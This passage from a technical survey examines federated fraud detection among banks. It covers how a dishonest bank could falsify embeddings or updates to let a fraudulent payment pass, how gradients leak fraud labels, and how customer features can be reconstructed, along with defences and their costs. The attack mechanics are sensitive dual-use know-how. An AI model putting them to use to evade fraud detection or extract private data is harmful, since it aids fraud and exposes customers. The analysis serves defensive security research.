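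| Embedding of the paying account | Sender's bank to network | The account's flags and outgoing activity | The flags, the activity figures or the embedding itself |
| Embedding of the receiving account | Receiver's bank to network | The account's flags and incoming activity | The flags, the activity figures or the embedding itself |
| Gradient for the paying account's embedding | Network to sender's bank | Whether the transfer is labelled as fraud | The network could steer the encoder towards disclosing a feature it wants to know |
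| Gradient for the receiving account's embedding | Network to receiver's bank | Whether the transfer is labelled as fraud | The same |
| Weights of the two encoders | Each bank to whoever averages them | Traces of the customers in the bank's data | A bank could send weights that shift the average |
| Averaged encoders | Whoever averages them to all banks | Patterns learned from other banks' customers | The averaging party could return altered weights |

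Khan and colleagues do not specify who computes the average, and the choice affects privacy. If the network computes it, the network has both the embeddings and the encoders that produced them, so it could try possible combinations of flags and activity figures in the encoder until the output matched the embedding it had received for Ben's account. If another organisation computes the average, the network would need help from that organisation or a bank to run the same search.

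In HybridFL, a dishonest Bank B could also affect embeddings for accounts it does not hold, because its encoder weights enter the average that every other bank uses. In a purely vertical system, it would control only its own encoder.

### What the designers assume about the parties

Khan and colleagues give no threat model for HybridFL. They stress that raw data stay with their owners, but leave analysis of what the embeddings disclose to future work. They also plan to add differential privacy or secure aggregation, which combines the parties' numbers so that nobody sees an individual contribution, but they do not mention false inputs in these plans.

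*Fed-RD* (Khan, Gupta and colleagues, 2024; a separate group despite the shared surname) is an earlier system for the same kind of data, with a more explicit threat model. It combines differential privacy with secure multi-party computation and mathematically analyses the privacy of the whole training process. It assumes that every party is honest-but-curious, that the parties do not collude, and that nobody has crafted the training data to do harm. The last assumption excludes the false flag on Ben's account from the threat model.

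*A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (Zhang, Drew and colleagues, 2023) also uses the SWIFT data. Its system, HyFL, differs from HybridFL in how the banks train their models. Each bank trains an autoencoder, a model that compresses and reconstructs account data, which requires no labels. A server averages the banks' models and returns the result. The banks then send compressed account data to the payment network, which trains an ordinary classifier on them. The payment network sends no gradients back, so the training messages do not reveal the fraud labels to the banks.

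Zhang and colleagues consider four privacy risks. An attacker might reconstruct training data from model updates, carry out membership inference or attribute inference, or leak embeddings to an outsider. To defend against these, they encrypt the banks' models before the server averages them, withhold the encoder from the network, and add random noise to the data before the network trains its classifier. The noise lowered their best classifier's AUPRC from 0.71 to 0.68. The network adds the noise after decrypting the embeddings, so the noise does not protect customers from the network itself, though it may protect them from people who query the finished classifier.

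Keeping the encoder from the network may offer less protection than Zhang and colleagues suppose. The only account information in their experiment is a status code from 0 to 11. Since all the banks use the same encoder, every account with a given code has the same embedding, and the network receives at most twelve different embeddings. It can group accounts by embedding without knowing what the codes mean. If it learns from any source that one account is frozen, it knows that every other account in that group is frozen too, at every bank.

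A dishonest bank could easily deceive this system by replacing the embedding for a frozen account with the one for an account that has no flags. Zhang and colleagues exclude this possibility by defining attackers as nodes that try to recover data but do not modify the model or the features. Their abstract describes an evaluation of the system's "robustness against common malicious attacks", but these attacks are attempts to extract private information. The paper does not examine whether the detector still works when a bank submits false data.

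In tests that varied the number of banks, HyFL's AUPRC fell from 0.70 with one or ten banks to 0.53 with 50, 100 or 200. That drop of about a quarter is a substantial loss for a network that connects many banks. Zhang and colleagues take the stable result at the higher numbers as a sign that the framework is robust, using the word in a third sense.

### How privacy protection can hide a false input

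Secure aggregation would address some of the leaks in HybridFL, but it would also remove information that the network might use to identify a dishonest bank. Qiu, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe a version for vertical systems in *Efficient Vertical Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*. They give financial crime as an example use, but their experiments concern bank marketing, personal income and online advertising.

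In their design, each pair of parties agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. Take the simple model from earlier, in which the network contributes 0.2, Bank A 1.1 and Bank B −0.3. The network and Bank A agree on 2, the network and Bank B on 3, and the two banks on 4. The parties then send the following numbers to an aggregator, which adds them up:

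- The network sends 0.2 + 2 + 3 = 5.2.
- Bank A sends 1.1 − 2 + 4 = 3.1.
- Bank B sends −0.3 − 3 − 4 = −7.3.

The random numbers cancel, so the total is 1.0, the same as without them. In the real system the numbers are far larger and change all the time, so the aggregator can't learn anything from a single message about the value behind it. Qiu and colleagues found this method to be between about 900 and 38,000 times faster than homomorphic encryption.

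If Bank B falsifies its value, the random numbers still cancel and the aggregator gets a total that looks valid. The aggregator cannot detect that the total is wrong or identify which party is responsible. In HybridFL as published, the network receives each bank's embedding separately, so it could compare an embedding with earlier ones from the same bank.

Qiu and colleagues assume honest-but-curious parties and acknowledge that active attackers might defeat their current system. They suggest that it could easily be extended to handle malicious parties by adding a public-key infrastructure, which lets a recipient verify who sent a message. This would stop an outsider from impersonating Bank B, but it would not stop a hacker inside Bank B from sending false embeddings, because they would carry the bank's genuine signature.

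## Horizontal and vertical fraud models facing one dishonest bank

A hacker who controls Bank B's computer can send false numbers in either a horizontal or a vertical system. In a horizontal system, the other banks send the same kind of numbers, so robust aggregation can often limit the damage. A vertical system lacks this safeguard because its participants send different kinds of numbers.

### The same attack in two designs

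Suppose five banks train copies of one model, and each sends a server its update for the same weight, say the one for payments into new accounts. Four honest banks send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and Bank B sends −50. The mean is −9.2, so if the server averages the updates, Bank B alone moves the weight in the opposite direction from the other four. The median is 1.0 whatever value Bank B sends.

In the simple vertical model from earlier, the network's embedding for the amount and time is 0.2, Bank A's embedding for Anna's account is 1.1 and Bank B's for Ben's account is −0.3. These numbers describe different things, and their median, 0.2, is just the network's own value. The median stays at 0.2 when Bank B sends −6, but only because a model that used the median would ignore both accounts.

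Some vertical systems merge embeddings position by position. *SplitNN-driven Vertical Partitioning* (2020) compares taking the average with taking the maximum, which gave almost the same F1 score on a bank-marketing dataset (0.46 and 0.47). A system could take the median instead, but that would work poorly for fraud detection. If only Bank B knows that Ben's account is frozen, its embedding should differ from the other two, and the median would discard the warning.

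### How robust aggregation works

The table applies five aggregation rules to the horizontal example.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all updates | −9.2 |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest | 0.97 |
| Krum | Picks the one bank whose whole update is closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 |
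| Centred clipping | Starts from a guess and limits how far each bank can pull it | 0.9 |

For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − q − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of banks and q is the maximum number of dishonest ones. It then picks the update with the lowest total. Here each update has two such neighbours, and the total is 0.01 for a bank that sent 1.0 and more than 5,000 for Bank B.

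Centred clipping computes

v + (1/n) Σ (xi − v) · min(1, τ/‖xi − v‖)

where xi is bank i's update, v is the starting guess and τ is the furthest that any bank can pull. The table uses v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, so Bank B's −50 counts as only 0.5.

These rules assume that poisoned updates lie geometrically far from honest ones, as *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) states. Other methods, described in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), avoid this assumption by having the server test each update on an evaluation dataset and give less weight to those that perform badly. But the server then needs reliable data of its own, which Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, considers not always realistic among regulated institutions.

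Nayak also simulated an attack on a classification task meant to resemble fraud detection, in which five of 20 institutions reversed and doubled their updates. The F1 score was 0.722 without an attack. Under attack, it was 0.030 with plain averaging and 0.393 with a trimmed mean, which recovered about half of the loss. When the institutions also added noise for differential privacy, the score fell to 0.119, because noise spreads out the honest updates and makes the false ones harder to separate. The data were artificial, and about 30% of the records belonged to the rarer class, far more than in real payments, so the pattern is more informative than the exact scores.

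Robust aggregation also needs enough honest participants. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a test with four participants, the same as the number of banks in the Indian pilot. With four participants, the median is the same as a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values, because both average the middle two. When two of the four participants attacked together, both rules failed as badly as plain averaging.

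### When an honest bank looks like an attacker

Suppose four banks see little mule-account fraud and send 0.1, 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 for the weight on payments into new accounts. A fifth bank, which has many mule accounts, sends 2.0. The server takes the median, 0.1, so it ignores the fifth bank's experience just as it ignored Bank B's attack.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this effect on handwritten digits. They gave 20 participants different kinds of data, made some digits much rarer than others and included no attackers. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, compared with 89.90% for Krum and 80.36% for the median. The models trained with Krum and the median had essentially learned only the two or three most common digits. That would be a serious failure in fraud detection, where fraud is the rare class that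 the model has to detect.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness with a "mimic" attack, in which dishonest participants copy the updates of one honest participant and give that participant's data too much influence. The server can't filter out the copies because an honest participant might send the same updates. With five attackers among 25 participants, accuracy was 92.73% for plain averaging, 64.27% for the median and 37.33% for Krum. The attack requires knowledge of another participant's updates, which a hacker inside Bank B might not have.

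Centred clipping performed much better, at 98.78% without attackers and 91.53% under the mimic attack. For the other rules, Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing. The server sorts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. These averages are more alike than the individual updates, so the rule is less likely to discard an honest bank's contribution. But one dishonest bank corrupts the average of its whole group. Five banks in groups of at most two form three groups, so two dishonest banks could corrupt two of the three averages.

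The problem is acute in fraud detection because banks collaborate to learn from the differences in their data. In the simulation by Roth and colleagues, some banks reached F1 scores above 0.94 on a type of fraud that was largely or entirely missing from their own training data. This was possible only because the server averaged in updates from banks that had seen it. If only one of the five banks had seen that fraud, taking the median of the updates instead might have removed much of the benefit.

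### DSFL: checking updates without seeing them

The threat model in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (Panth and Nigam, 2026) includes a bank that sends random noise or a backdoor. The paper's horizontal system, Dynamic Sharded Federated Learning (DSFL), combines secure aggregation with a check on the updates.

In each round, DSFL sorts the banks into new random groups. Within a group, pairs of banks mask their updates with shared random numbers, as in Qiu and colleagues' system. Because banks pair up only within their group, 1,000 banks in groups of 20 need 9,500 pairs instead of 499,500. If a bank drops out, the others in its group send the server the secrets they shared with that bank, so it can remove the leftover random numbers.

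In this check, each bank commits to its masked update before the server reveals a random list of numbers. The bank then multiplies the two lists position by position and sends the sum as a tag. For an update of (3, 5) and a random list of (2, 7), the tag is 3 × 2 + 5 × 7 = 41. If someone later changes the update to (3, 6), the sum becomes 48 and no longer matches the tag. The server can run this test on the totals without seeing any bank's true update.

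But Bank B computes its own tag. If it reverses its update to (−3, −5) before committing to it, the correct tag is −41 and the update passes. Panth and Nigam acknowledge that the tags expose only updates that do not match them, so a harmful update with a correct tag goes undetected.

Panth and Nigam suggest applying robust aggregation to the decrypted total. This would not be enough by itself, because a median needs several values to compare and there is only one total. The server could compare the totals of the groups instead, much as in bucketing. With 1,000 banks, it would have 50 group totals, and one dishonest bank could spoil only one of them. Their experiment had ten banks in two groups, and the median of two totals is the same as their mean.

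That experiment used 284,807 real card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. Panth and Nigam divided them among simulated banks by transaction amount. The joint model caught 91.2% of the frauds in the test data, compared with an average of 68% for models that each bank trained alone. The test data held a fifth of the transactions, so it probably included about 98 frauds, of which the joint model would have caught about 90 and the separate models an average of about 67. These percentages measure recall, which doesn't count false alarms.

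Panth and Nigam estimate that aggregation among 1,000 banks would take 12.4 seconds, compared with 420.5 seconds with Paillier encryption. They extrapolated both figures from tests with ten banks on one machine and left out network delays.

### The 2022 comparison

In *Analyzing the Robustness of Decentralized Horizontal and Vertical Federated Learning Architectures*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) tested the same attacker in both designs. Seven participants, one of them dishonest, trained models to recognise handwritten digits. In the horizontal design, each participant had complete images and trained the whole model before passing it to the next participant. In the vertical design, each had four of the 28 rows of every image and sent 64 numbers to the active party.

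The attacker multiplied its gradients by a fixed factor before updating its weights. A factor of −1 makes the model worse at the rate honest training would improve it.

| Factor | Horizontal accuracy | Vertical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| 0 (the attacker does not train) | 0.957 | 0.921 |
| −1 | 0.918 | 0.148 |
| −10 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

At −1, the horizontal model stayed usable because the six honest participants kept correcting the weights that the seventh had damaged. In the vertical design, the others could not repair the attacker's bottom model because only the attacker could change it. The vertical model's accuracy fell close to 0.10, the level of random guessing among ten digits.

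Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues also planted a backdoor by marking some training images. It worked in both designs when the attacker marked at least 1% of its images. At 0.5%, the horizontal model classified 21% of the marked test images correctly, while the vertical model classified practically none correctly. But the vertical attacker was the active party, which holds the labels, so the result is weak evidence about a dishonest bank that has no labels.

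Neither design had any defence. The horizontal one passed a single model along a chain, so there was no server that could take a median. With a server and robust aggregation, the horizontal model would probably have performed much better at −10, since a median limits an update's influence whatever its size. The experiment therefore shows an advantage of the horizontal split itself, and probably understates the advantage of a well-defended horizontal system. It covered one image task, with each result averaged over three training runs, so it cannot show how large the gap would be for payments.

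At the time, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues found that research on attacks against vertical learning dealt with privacy and neglected attacks meant to degrade the model. That gap has since narrowed. By 2026, Zhao and colleagues had collected nine backdoor attacks and eight defences for a vertical benchmark. But their benchmark has no horizontal counterpart, and Nayak's work and Panth and Nigam's cover only horizontal learning, so none of these studies repeats the 2022 comparison with defences for both kinds of model.

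### Protecting only half of a mixed design

HybridFL, the system tested on the SWIFT data, uses both kinds of message. Its ten banks average their encoders, and each bank also sends embeddings for individual transfers to the network.

Robust aggregation can protect the averaging step from a dishonest bank. If nine banks send about 1.0 for an encoder weight and Bank B sends −50, the mean is −4.1 and the median is 1.0. Khan and colleagues use plain averaging, but they could replace it with a median or centred clipping without changing the rest of the design. The replacement would not have helped in their smaller experiment because it had only two banks.

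Bank B sends the embedding for Ben's account straight to the network, so it doesn't pass through this average. No other bank holds Ben's account, so there are no other embeddings of it to take a median over. Bank B also doesn't have to use the averaged encoder. It could submit honest weights in every round and still send a false embedding whenever Ben receives a payment.

False embeddings during training could also affect the other banks' encoders indirectly. They change the top model, which produces the gradients that all the banks use to adjust their encoders. If this pushed the honest encoders in the same wrong direction, the median would shift in that direction too.

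### The cost of excluding a bank

In a horizontal system, the server can leave Bank B out of the next round. The factor of 0 in the 2022 experiment had the same effect as removing one participant, and it lowered the horizontal model's accuracy by half a percentage point. The server's operator may also want to remove Bank B's earlier influence on the model by retraining or by "unlearning", which aims for a similar result with less work.

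*Vertical Federated Unlearning via Backdoor Certification* (2024) explains why horizontal unlearning methods do not carry over directly to vertical models. Excluding a horizontal participant removes whole records, whereas excluding a vertical one removes some features from every record the parties share. *Forgetting Any Data at Any Time* (2025) treats removing a vertical party as equivalent to retraining the model with all of that party's data set to zero, and proposes a method that works even when some parties are offline. Unlearning can remove a dishonest party's influence without retraining from scratch, but it cannot replace the information that only that party had.

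The loss from excluding a party depends on how many others share its role. If a bank and a single credit bureau train a model together, excluding the bureau ends the collaboration. In HybridFL, if customers paid one another at random, excluding one of ten equal banks would leave 18% of transfers missing one of their two bank embeddings and 1% missing both. The performance gap between HybridFL and the network alone on the SWIFT data gives a rough estimate of the loss for the 1% missing both.

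The network would still need a top model that can handle gaps, such as the one Valdeira and colleagues designed. Bank B's customers would also keep making and receiving payments. If criminals learned that the network no longer had Bank B's account data, they would have a reason to open accounts there.

### What the network can check

The vertical design gives the defender one advantage. The network receives a separate embedding from each bank for every transfer, unless secure aggregation hides it, while a horizontal server receives only updates that each summarize many payments. Zhao and colleagues point out that the active party can therefore check whether the parties' embeddings are consistent.

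For instance, the network could use past transfers to learn which values from Bank B usually accompany a given pair of values from itself and Bank A. Suppose that for transfers like Anna's, Bank B's value has always been between −1 and 1. A value of −6 would stand out. But Bank B could send −0.9, which looks normal and lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.60. If the network raises an alarm at 0.7, the payment goes through. The check still limits Bank B, because such a small change could not hide a payment that looks clearly fraudulent from the other two embeddings.

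The network also needs a clean reference set of embeddings that it can trust to be honest. Zhao and colleagues found that every defence designed specifically for vertical learning relies on such a set, openly or implicitly, but the network's archive isn't clean if Bank B has been dishonest from the start.

False alarms limit the check further. A rule that flags the most unusual 1% of receiving banks' embeddings would flag about 5,000 of the 500,000 transfers in the SWIFT test set, which probably contains only about 550 frauds. The rule may be good enough to decide which bank to question, but not to block payments.

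Consistency checks are also weakest where a bank's information is most valuable. If the network could predict Bank B's embedding accurately from the other two, that embedding would add little information. The flag on Ben's account is useful because the other embeddings do not reveal it.

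## Leaks of fraud labels and customer features

A bank that follows the training protocol can still learn the fraud labels. In every training round, the payment network sends it gradients calculated from those labels, and an honest-but-curious bank can store the gradients and infer the labels from them. The payment network can likewise reconstruct a bank's account data from the embeddings the bank sends.

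### What a fraud label gives away

Bank B may infer from a fraud label on Anna's payment that someone is investigating Ben. EU law generally forbids firms to reveal that they have reported a suspicion, and a leak through gradients could reveal such a report unintentionally. The label may also be wrong. In the SWIFT data, it marks any abnormal payment, so a bank that inferred it might close Ben's account over a transfer that was merely unusual.

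Labels have commercial value too. Bank B knows which bank sent each payment, so it could count the payments from Bank A that are labelled as fraud and estimate how much fraud Bank A's customers suffer. *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a participant could use stolen labels to build a competing business or sell them to criminals. A criminal could then see which of his own payments the network had missed and keep using the methods that worked.

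### Reading labels from the size of a gradient

With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient at the score is p − y, the score minus the label. In the SWIFT data, one transfer in 904 is fraudulent. Suppose a model early in training has learned only this base rate and scores every transfer 1/904, or 0.0011. The gradient is then 0.0011 for a legitimate transfer and −0.9989 for a fraudulent one, about 900 times as large in magnitude. If a batch of 128 transfers contains one fraud, the bank sees 127 very small gradients and one large one.

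In most systems a top model stands between the embedding and the score, so the bank receives a list of numbers instead of p − y itself. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, explain why this hides very little. By the chain rule, the bank's gradient is

g = (p − y) · ∇h

where ∇h describes how the top model's output, before its conversion to a probability, responds to each number in the embedding. The size of ∇h was similar for both classes in their experiments, so the size of g depended mainly on p − y. They ranked records by gradient size on Criteo, a dataset for predicting clicks on online advertisements, and measured the leak by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 would mean no leak and 1 a complete one. It stayed above 0.9 at every point they checked in the first 500 training steps.

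The direction of the gradient also leaks the label. Gradients point in broadly the same direction for records of the same class and in different directions for records of opposite classes. A bank that knows fraud is rare can therefore group the records by gradient direction and treat the smaller group as the frauds. When Li, Sun and colleagues gave the attacker one positive gradient for comparison, the labels leaked completely. *LEA* (2026), which compares label inference attacks and proposes a new one, notes that both methods work on two-class tasks even if the active party keeps a top model.

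### How training and class weights change the signal

An untrained model might give every payment a score of 0.5, in which case the gradients of frauds and legitimate payments are the same size and differ only in sign. As the model learns that fraud is rare, the gradients of frauds become larger than those of legitimate payments, but they shrink again for the frauds that the model learns to recognise. A fraud scored at 0.9 has a gradient of size 0.1, while a legitimate payment wrongly scored at 0.8 has one of size 0.8. Large gradients then come from the model's mistakes in either class. However, the bank can keep the gradients from every round and use those from the rounds that separated the classes best.

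The evidence is mixed on whether label attacks work better late in training. *ExPLoit* (2021) reports that the size attack on Criteo became more accurate in later passes through the data. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the differences between classes diminish as training settles, but its experiments used images with ten or more classes. Fraud detection has two very unequal classes, so the Criteo result is probably the better guide.

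HybridFL weights frauds by 0.99 and legitimate payments by 0.01, so their gradients differ in size from the first round. If every score is 0.5, a fraud's gradient is 99 times as large as a legitimate payment's. Other weights would not remove the difference for long. Once training reaches the best single score for all payments, the gradients add up to zero. Because there are 903 legitimate payments for each fraud, a fraud's gradient must then be 903 times as large as a legitimate payment's, with or without class weights. Fu and colleagues show that weighting also leaves the signs of the gradients unchanged.

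### Inferring labels from the bank's own model

Fu and colleagues developed three attacks. The direct attack uses the sign of the gradient to infer labels, as in the first section's example of a model that simply adds the embeddings. It works only if the system has no trainable top model. In their tests, it identified every training label correctly on all six datasets.

Model completion also works when there is a top model. Bank B's encoder is trained to produce numbers that help predict fraud, so it contains information about the labels. The attacker adds a small classifier on top of the encoder and trains the two together on a few records whose labels it knows. On CIFAR-10, with each photograph cut in half between two parties, an attacker with 40 known labels correctly inferred 80.2% of the 50,000 training labels. With ten known labels, the attack reached 65.5%, while a model of the same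 design that started from an untrained encoder reached 11.6%, barely above chance.

A bank would have little trouble finding known labels, because its own customers report frauds. The attack on Criteo used 50 labels per class, and at the SWIFT rate 50 frauds would turn up in about 45,000 payments. The attacker's accuracy there was 68.3%, compared with 71.3% for the joint model on its own task. Model completion also works on new records, so Bank B could use it to score accounts that were never in the training data. (An attacker can also use inferred labels to plant a backdoor.)

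The active attack strengthens model completion by having the dishonest party take larger steps when it adjusts its encoder, which makes the top model rely more on that encoder's output. This raised label inference accuracy from 80.2% to 84.8% on CIFAR-10, but only from 68.3% to 68.8% on Criteo. The joint model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% to 81.4%, a change that the active party could easily overlook.

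An attacker with fewer features learns less. With an eighth of the Criteo features, model completion hardly worked, and its active version reached about 60% on a task where guessing gives 50%. On medical images divided among ten parties, the active attack had an F1 score of 0.64, which rose to 0.76 when the attacker added features that overlapped with other parties' features. A bank could try adding payment amounts and times, which it already records for its own customers.

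### The 2026 re-examination

An attack on photographs might succeed because photographs of the same class resemble one another, even if the encoder has learned nothing from the labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this possibility on five image datasets: handwritten digits, two collections of small photographs, house numbers and German traffic signs. They estimated the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. The highest value in the top model was 13 to 307 times the highest value in the bottom models. The gap grew with the number of passive parties, an effect they call model compensation.

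Liu, Xu and colleagues then changed the task so that the labels no longer matched the natural groups in the images. For the digits, one new task was to tell odd numbers from even ones. The joint model stayed as accurate, but the reported score for model completion dropped from 93.9% to 18.7%. They conclude that the high accuracy of such attacks is largely an illusion.

Most of that drop seems to come from how they adjust the scores. Because the new task is easier to guess, they divide the attack's accuracy by the new task's chance level and multiply it by the original task's. For odd and even digits, this means dividing by 50% and multiplying by 10%, so a perfect attack would score only 20%. A score of 18.7% corresponds to an unadjusted accuracy of about 93%, almost the same as on the original task. Other results support their conclusion better. On the house numbers, the score of an attack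 that clusters embeddings fell from 20.5% to 9.6%, below the chance level of 10%, although the attack was already weak.

Their mathematical argument also has a gap. They prove that information about the label increases from layer to layer, but the proof treats the label as the model's final output, which is its prediction. The true fraud label exists before the model runs, and processing Ben's account data cannot add information about it, though it can make the existing information easier to use.

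For payments, the re-examination gives reason to doubt attacks based on clusters. The most obvious groups among a bank's accounts are probably businesses and private customers, not criminals and honest people. Model completion depends less on such groups, because the attacker supplies examples of fraud. The sign attack was "virtually unaffected" in the experiments. It is generally restricted to two-class tasks, which is one reason Liu, Xu and colleagues consider it impractical, but fraud detection is a two-class task.

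Liu, Xu and colleagues also propose moving layers from the bottom models to the top model as a defence. The bottom models then process their inputs less and have less opportunity to learn the labels. Moving three layers reduced the accuracy of the cluster attack from 73.0% to 20.5% on house numbers and from 94.7% to 85.5% on digits. The accuracy of the model completion attack fell from 83.9% to 64.5% on house numbers and from 96.5% to 93.9% on digits. The joint model's accuracy hardly changed, and total computation stayed the same. But, as they acknowledge, an embedding that has passed through fewer layers contains more of the original features. In fraud detection, the defence would therefore expose more of the banks' customer data while protecting the network's labels.

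### Reconstructing customer data

The active party can sometimes infer a feature from the score alone. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) assumes that encryption hides every intermediate message but that the active party knows the finished model's weights. Suppose the network contributes 0.4 to the sum, and Bank B contributes 1.5 if Ben's account has a warning flag and 0 if it does not. A score of 0.87 corresponds to a sum of 1.9. The network subtracts its own 0.4, gets 1.5 and knows that the account has a flag.

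A model with c classes gives the attacker c − 1 equations, so a fraud detector with two classes gives only one, which usually has many solutions if several features are unknown. Luo and colleagues therefore describe another attack for more complex models. The attacker collects many predictions and learns how its own features relate to the missing ones. The attack works best when the two sets of features are closely correlated.

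In HybridFL the network receives far more than a score, because it sees 64 numbers for each account. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *URVFL*, show how a malicious active party can make such embeddings easier to decode. The attack has three steps:

1. Before joint training, the attacker takes auxiliary records for which it has all the features. It trains an encoder that resembles the victim's and a decoder that turns embeddings back into features.
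2. During joint training, it replaces the top model with a discriminator, which tries to identify each record's label and tell the victim's embeddings from those of the attacker's encoder. The gradients it sends push the victim's encoder to imitate the attacker's.
3. The attacker feeds the victim's embeddings into its decoder, along with embeddings of its own features.

Yao and colleagues tested URVFL on data from credit-card customers, some of whom had defaulted. The attacker had 11 features and tried to reconstruct the other 12. The features were rescaled so that always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of about 1. URVFL's error was 0.42, while three earlier attacks on vertical federated learning had errors between 0.91 and 1.18. The reconstruction is rough, but it is a serious leak for a system meant to keep the data private. On a dataset from internet-connected devices,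 URVFL again did best, but its error was 1.38, apparently worse than guessing the average.

Much of the attack's success on the credit data seems to come from the attacker's own features. In a separate test, the attacker tried to reconstruct 30% of the features, and its error was 0.83 with no features of its own and 0.52 with the other 70%. A flag that bears little relation to the network's payment data would therefore be harder to recover, and these are the flags that the network can get only from the banks.

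Another obstacle for the attacker is obtaining auxiliary records. Yao and colleagues gave the attacker a set of complete records one-tenth the size of the training set. A payment network does not normally have complete records for bank accounts, but if one of ten participating banks colluded with it, that bank could supply roughly enough.

A bank would also struggle to notice the attack. One existing detector, SplitGuard, sends some batches with random labels and checks whether the gradients change as they should. Another, Gradient Scrutinizer, compares the gradients of same-label records with those of different-label records. URVFL evaded both because its gradients depend on the labels, as they do in honest training. Gradient Scrutinizer did not work at all on the credit data, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the small number of features and the 77-to-23 split between the classes. The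 classes in payment data are much more unequal. A bank without labels also could not run either check as designed.

### What protection costs when fraud is rare

The active party can change the gradients before sending them. Fu and colleagues tested several such changes on CIFAR-10 against the direct attack, which is 100% accurate without a defence. Random guessing would be 10% accurate in both columns.

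| Change to the gradients | Accuracy of label inference | Accuracy of the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 49.1% | 83.2% |
| Ten times as much noise | 24.5% | 71.9% |
| Keep only the largest 25% of values | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| Keep only the largest 10% of values | 0.6% | 10.0% |
| Select values at random and add noise | 38.9% | 82.2% |

Neither light noise nor random selection was a good defence against model completion. Random selection with noise reduced the active attack's accuracy to about 25%, but it also lowered the joint model's accuracy from 81% to about 40%. This trade-off is hard to avoid because the attack uses the same encoder that makes the joint model useful.

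Noise is likely to harm the model more in fraud detection than on balanced image data. If every score in the simple model is at the base rate and the network adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each gradient, the bank can still rank a random fraud ahead of a random legitimate payment 76% of the time. Over the 810,563 transfers in HybridFL's experiment, the gradients of the roughly 900 frauds add up to about 900, and so does the noise. If half the transfers were fraudulent and every score were 0.5, the frauds' total would be about 225 times the noise. Further passes through the data help the model average out the noise, but they also help the bank, which receives a new noisy gradient for each payment on every pass. After ten passes at the same scores, the bank could rank the fraud ahead about 99% of the time.

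Li, Sun and colleagues propose a defence called Marvell, which adapts the noise to each class to minimise what the best possible attacker could learn. It balanced privacy and accuracy better than plain noise. They argue that differential privacy does not suit the problem, because it hides whether a record took part in training, which the bank already knows. But Marvell protects only the gradients. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack that infers labels from outliers among the embeddings, even when Marvell is in use.

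Gradient compression, which keeps only the largest values, could make fraud labels easier to infer. Early in training, the largest values in a batch belong to the fraudulent payment. If the network compressed the batch as a whole, it might delete the gradients of the legitimate payments and send the bank little except the gradient of the fraudulent one.

*LADSG* (2025) combines fake gradients, altered labels and a check for abnormal gradients. It reports that this reduced attack success by up to 60% on six datasets, with an accuracy loss under 5%. Accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection, so this figure does not show how much the defence would weaken detection on payments. None of these defences has a published AUPRC on payment data. The noise in HyFL has one, but it protects against outsiders, not a participant.

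Defences for customer features also reduce the joint model's accuracy. On handwritten digits, Yao and colleagues added noise to the embeddings until accuracy fell from 99.1% to 94.0%. The noise raised the reconstruction error of the URVFL attack from 0.013 to 0.047, but the attack still recovered recognisable information about the images.

Encryption adds computing time but need not reduce detection quality. It can hide each payment's gradient and show the bank only the total for a batch. However, *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) describes how a passive party can infer the individual labels from that total.

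A cruder version of this attack is possible because fraud is rare. Suppose that a party takes part in every transfer, that the network reshuffles the batches on each pass, and that a batch containing a fraud has a visibly larger total. With 128 transfers per batch, a legitimate payment shares its batch with a fraud about 13% of the time. After five passes, only about 30 of the 810,000 legitimate payments would have shared a batch with a fraud every time, and the party could not tell these from the roughly 900 frauds. With batches of 904, the attack would still work but would need about 22 passes.

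Secure multi-party computation can also hide the batch totals and the finished encoders. This would block both model completion and the gradient attacks, and the network would also lack the weights it needs to solve for Ben's flag. However, the cryptographic designs mentioned in the first section do not protect deep neural networks this completely.

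## One participant changing the joint fraud score

A bank that wants a fraudulent payment to go through can send a false number when the network requests information about the account, even if the bank doesn't know the fraud labels. In the example below, the network's model adds up the evidence on Anna's payment to Ben. The numbers are illustrative, and the bias of −3.0 reflects that most payments are legitimate.

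| Part of the score | Bank B tells the truth | Bank B lies |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Transaction (network) | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Anna's account (Bank A) | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Ben's account (Bank B) | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability of fraud | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Bank B can let this payment through by withholding its warning. The transaction and Anna's account contribute only +2.0 against a bias of −3.0, so if the network raises an alarm at a score of 0.5, any value below +1.0 from Bank B prevents the alarm. A value of −0.5 would not look strange, because Bank B might honestly report it for an old account without warning flags.

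Decision trees have the same weakness. In the earlier SecureBoost example, Bank B could claim that Ben's new account is an old one, which would lower the estimated probability of fraud from 0.57 to 0.25.

### Inputs that outweigh every other party

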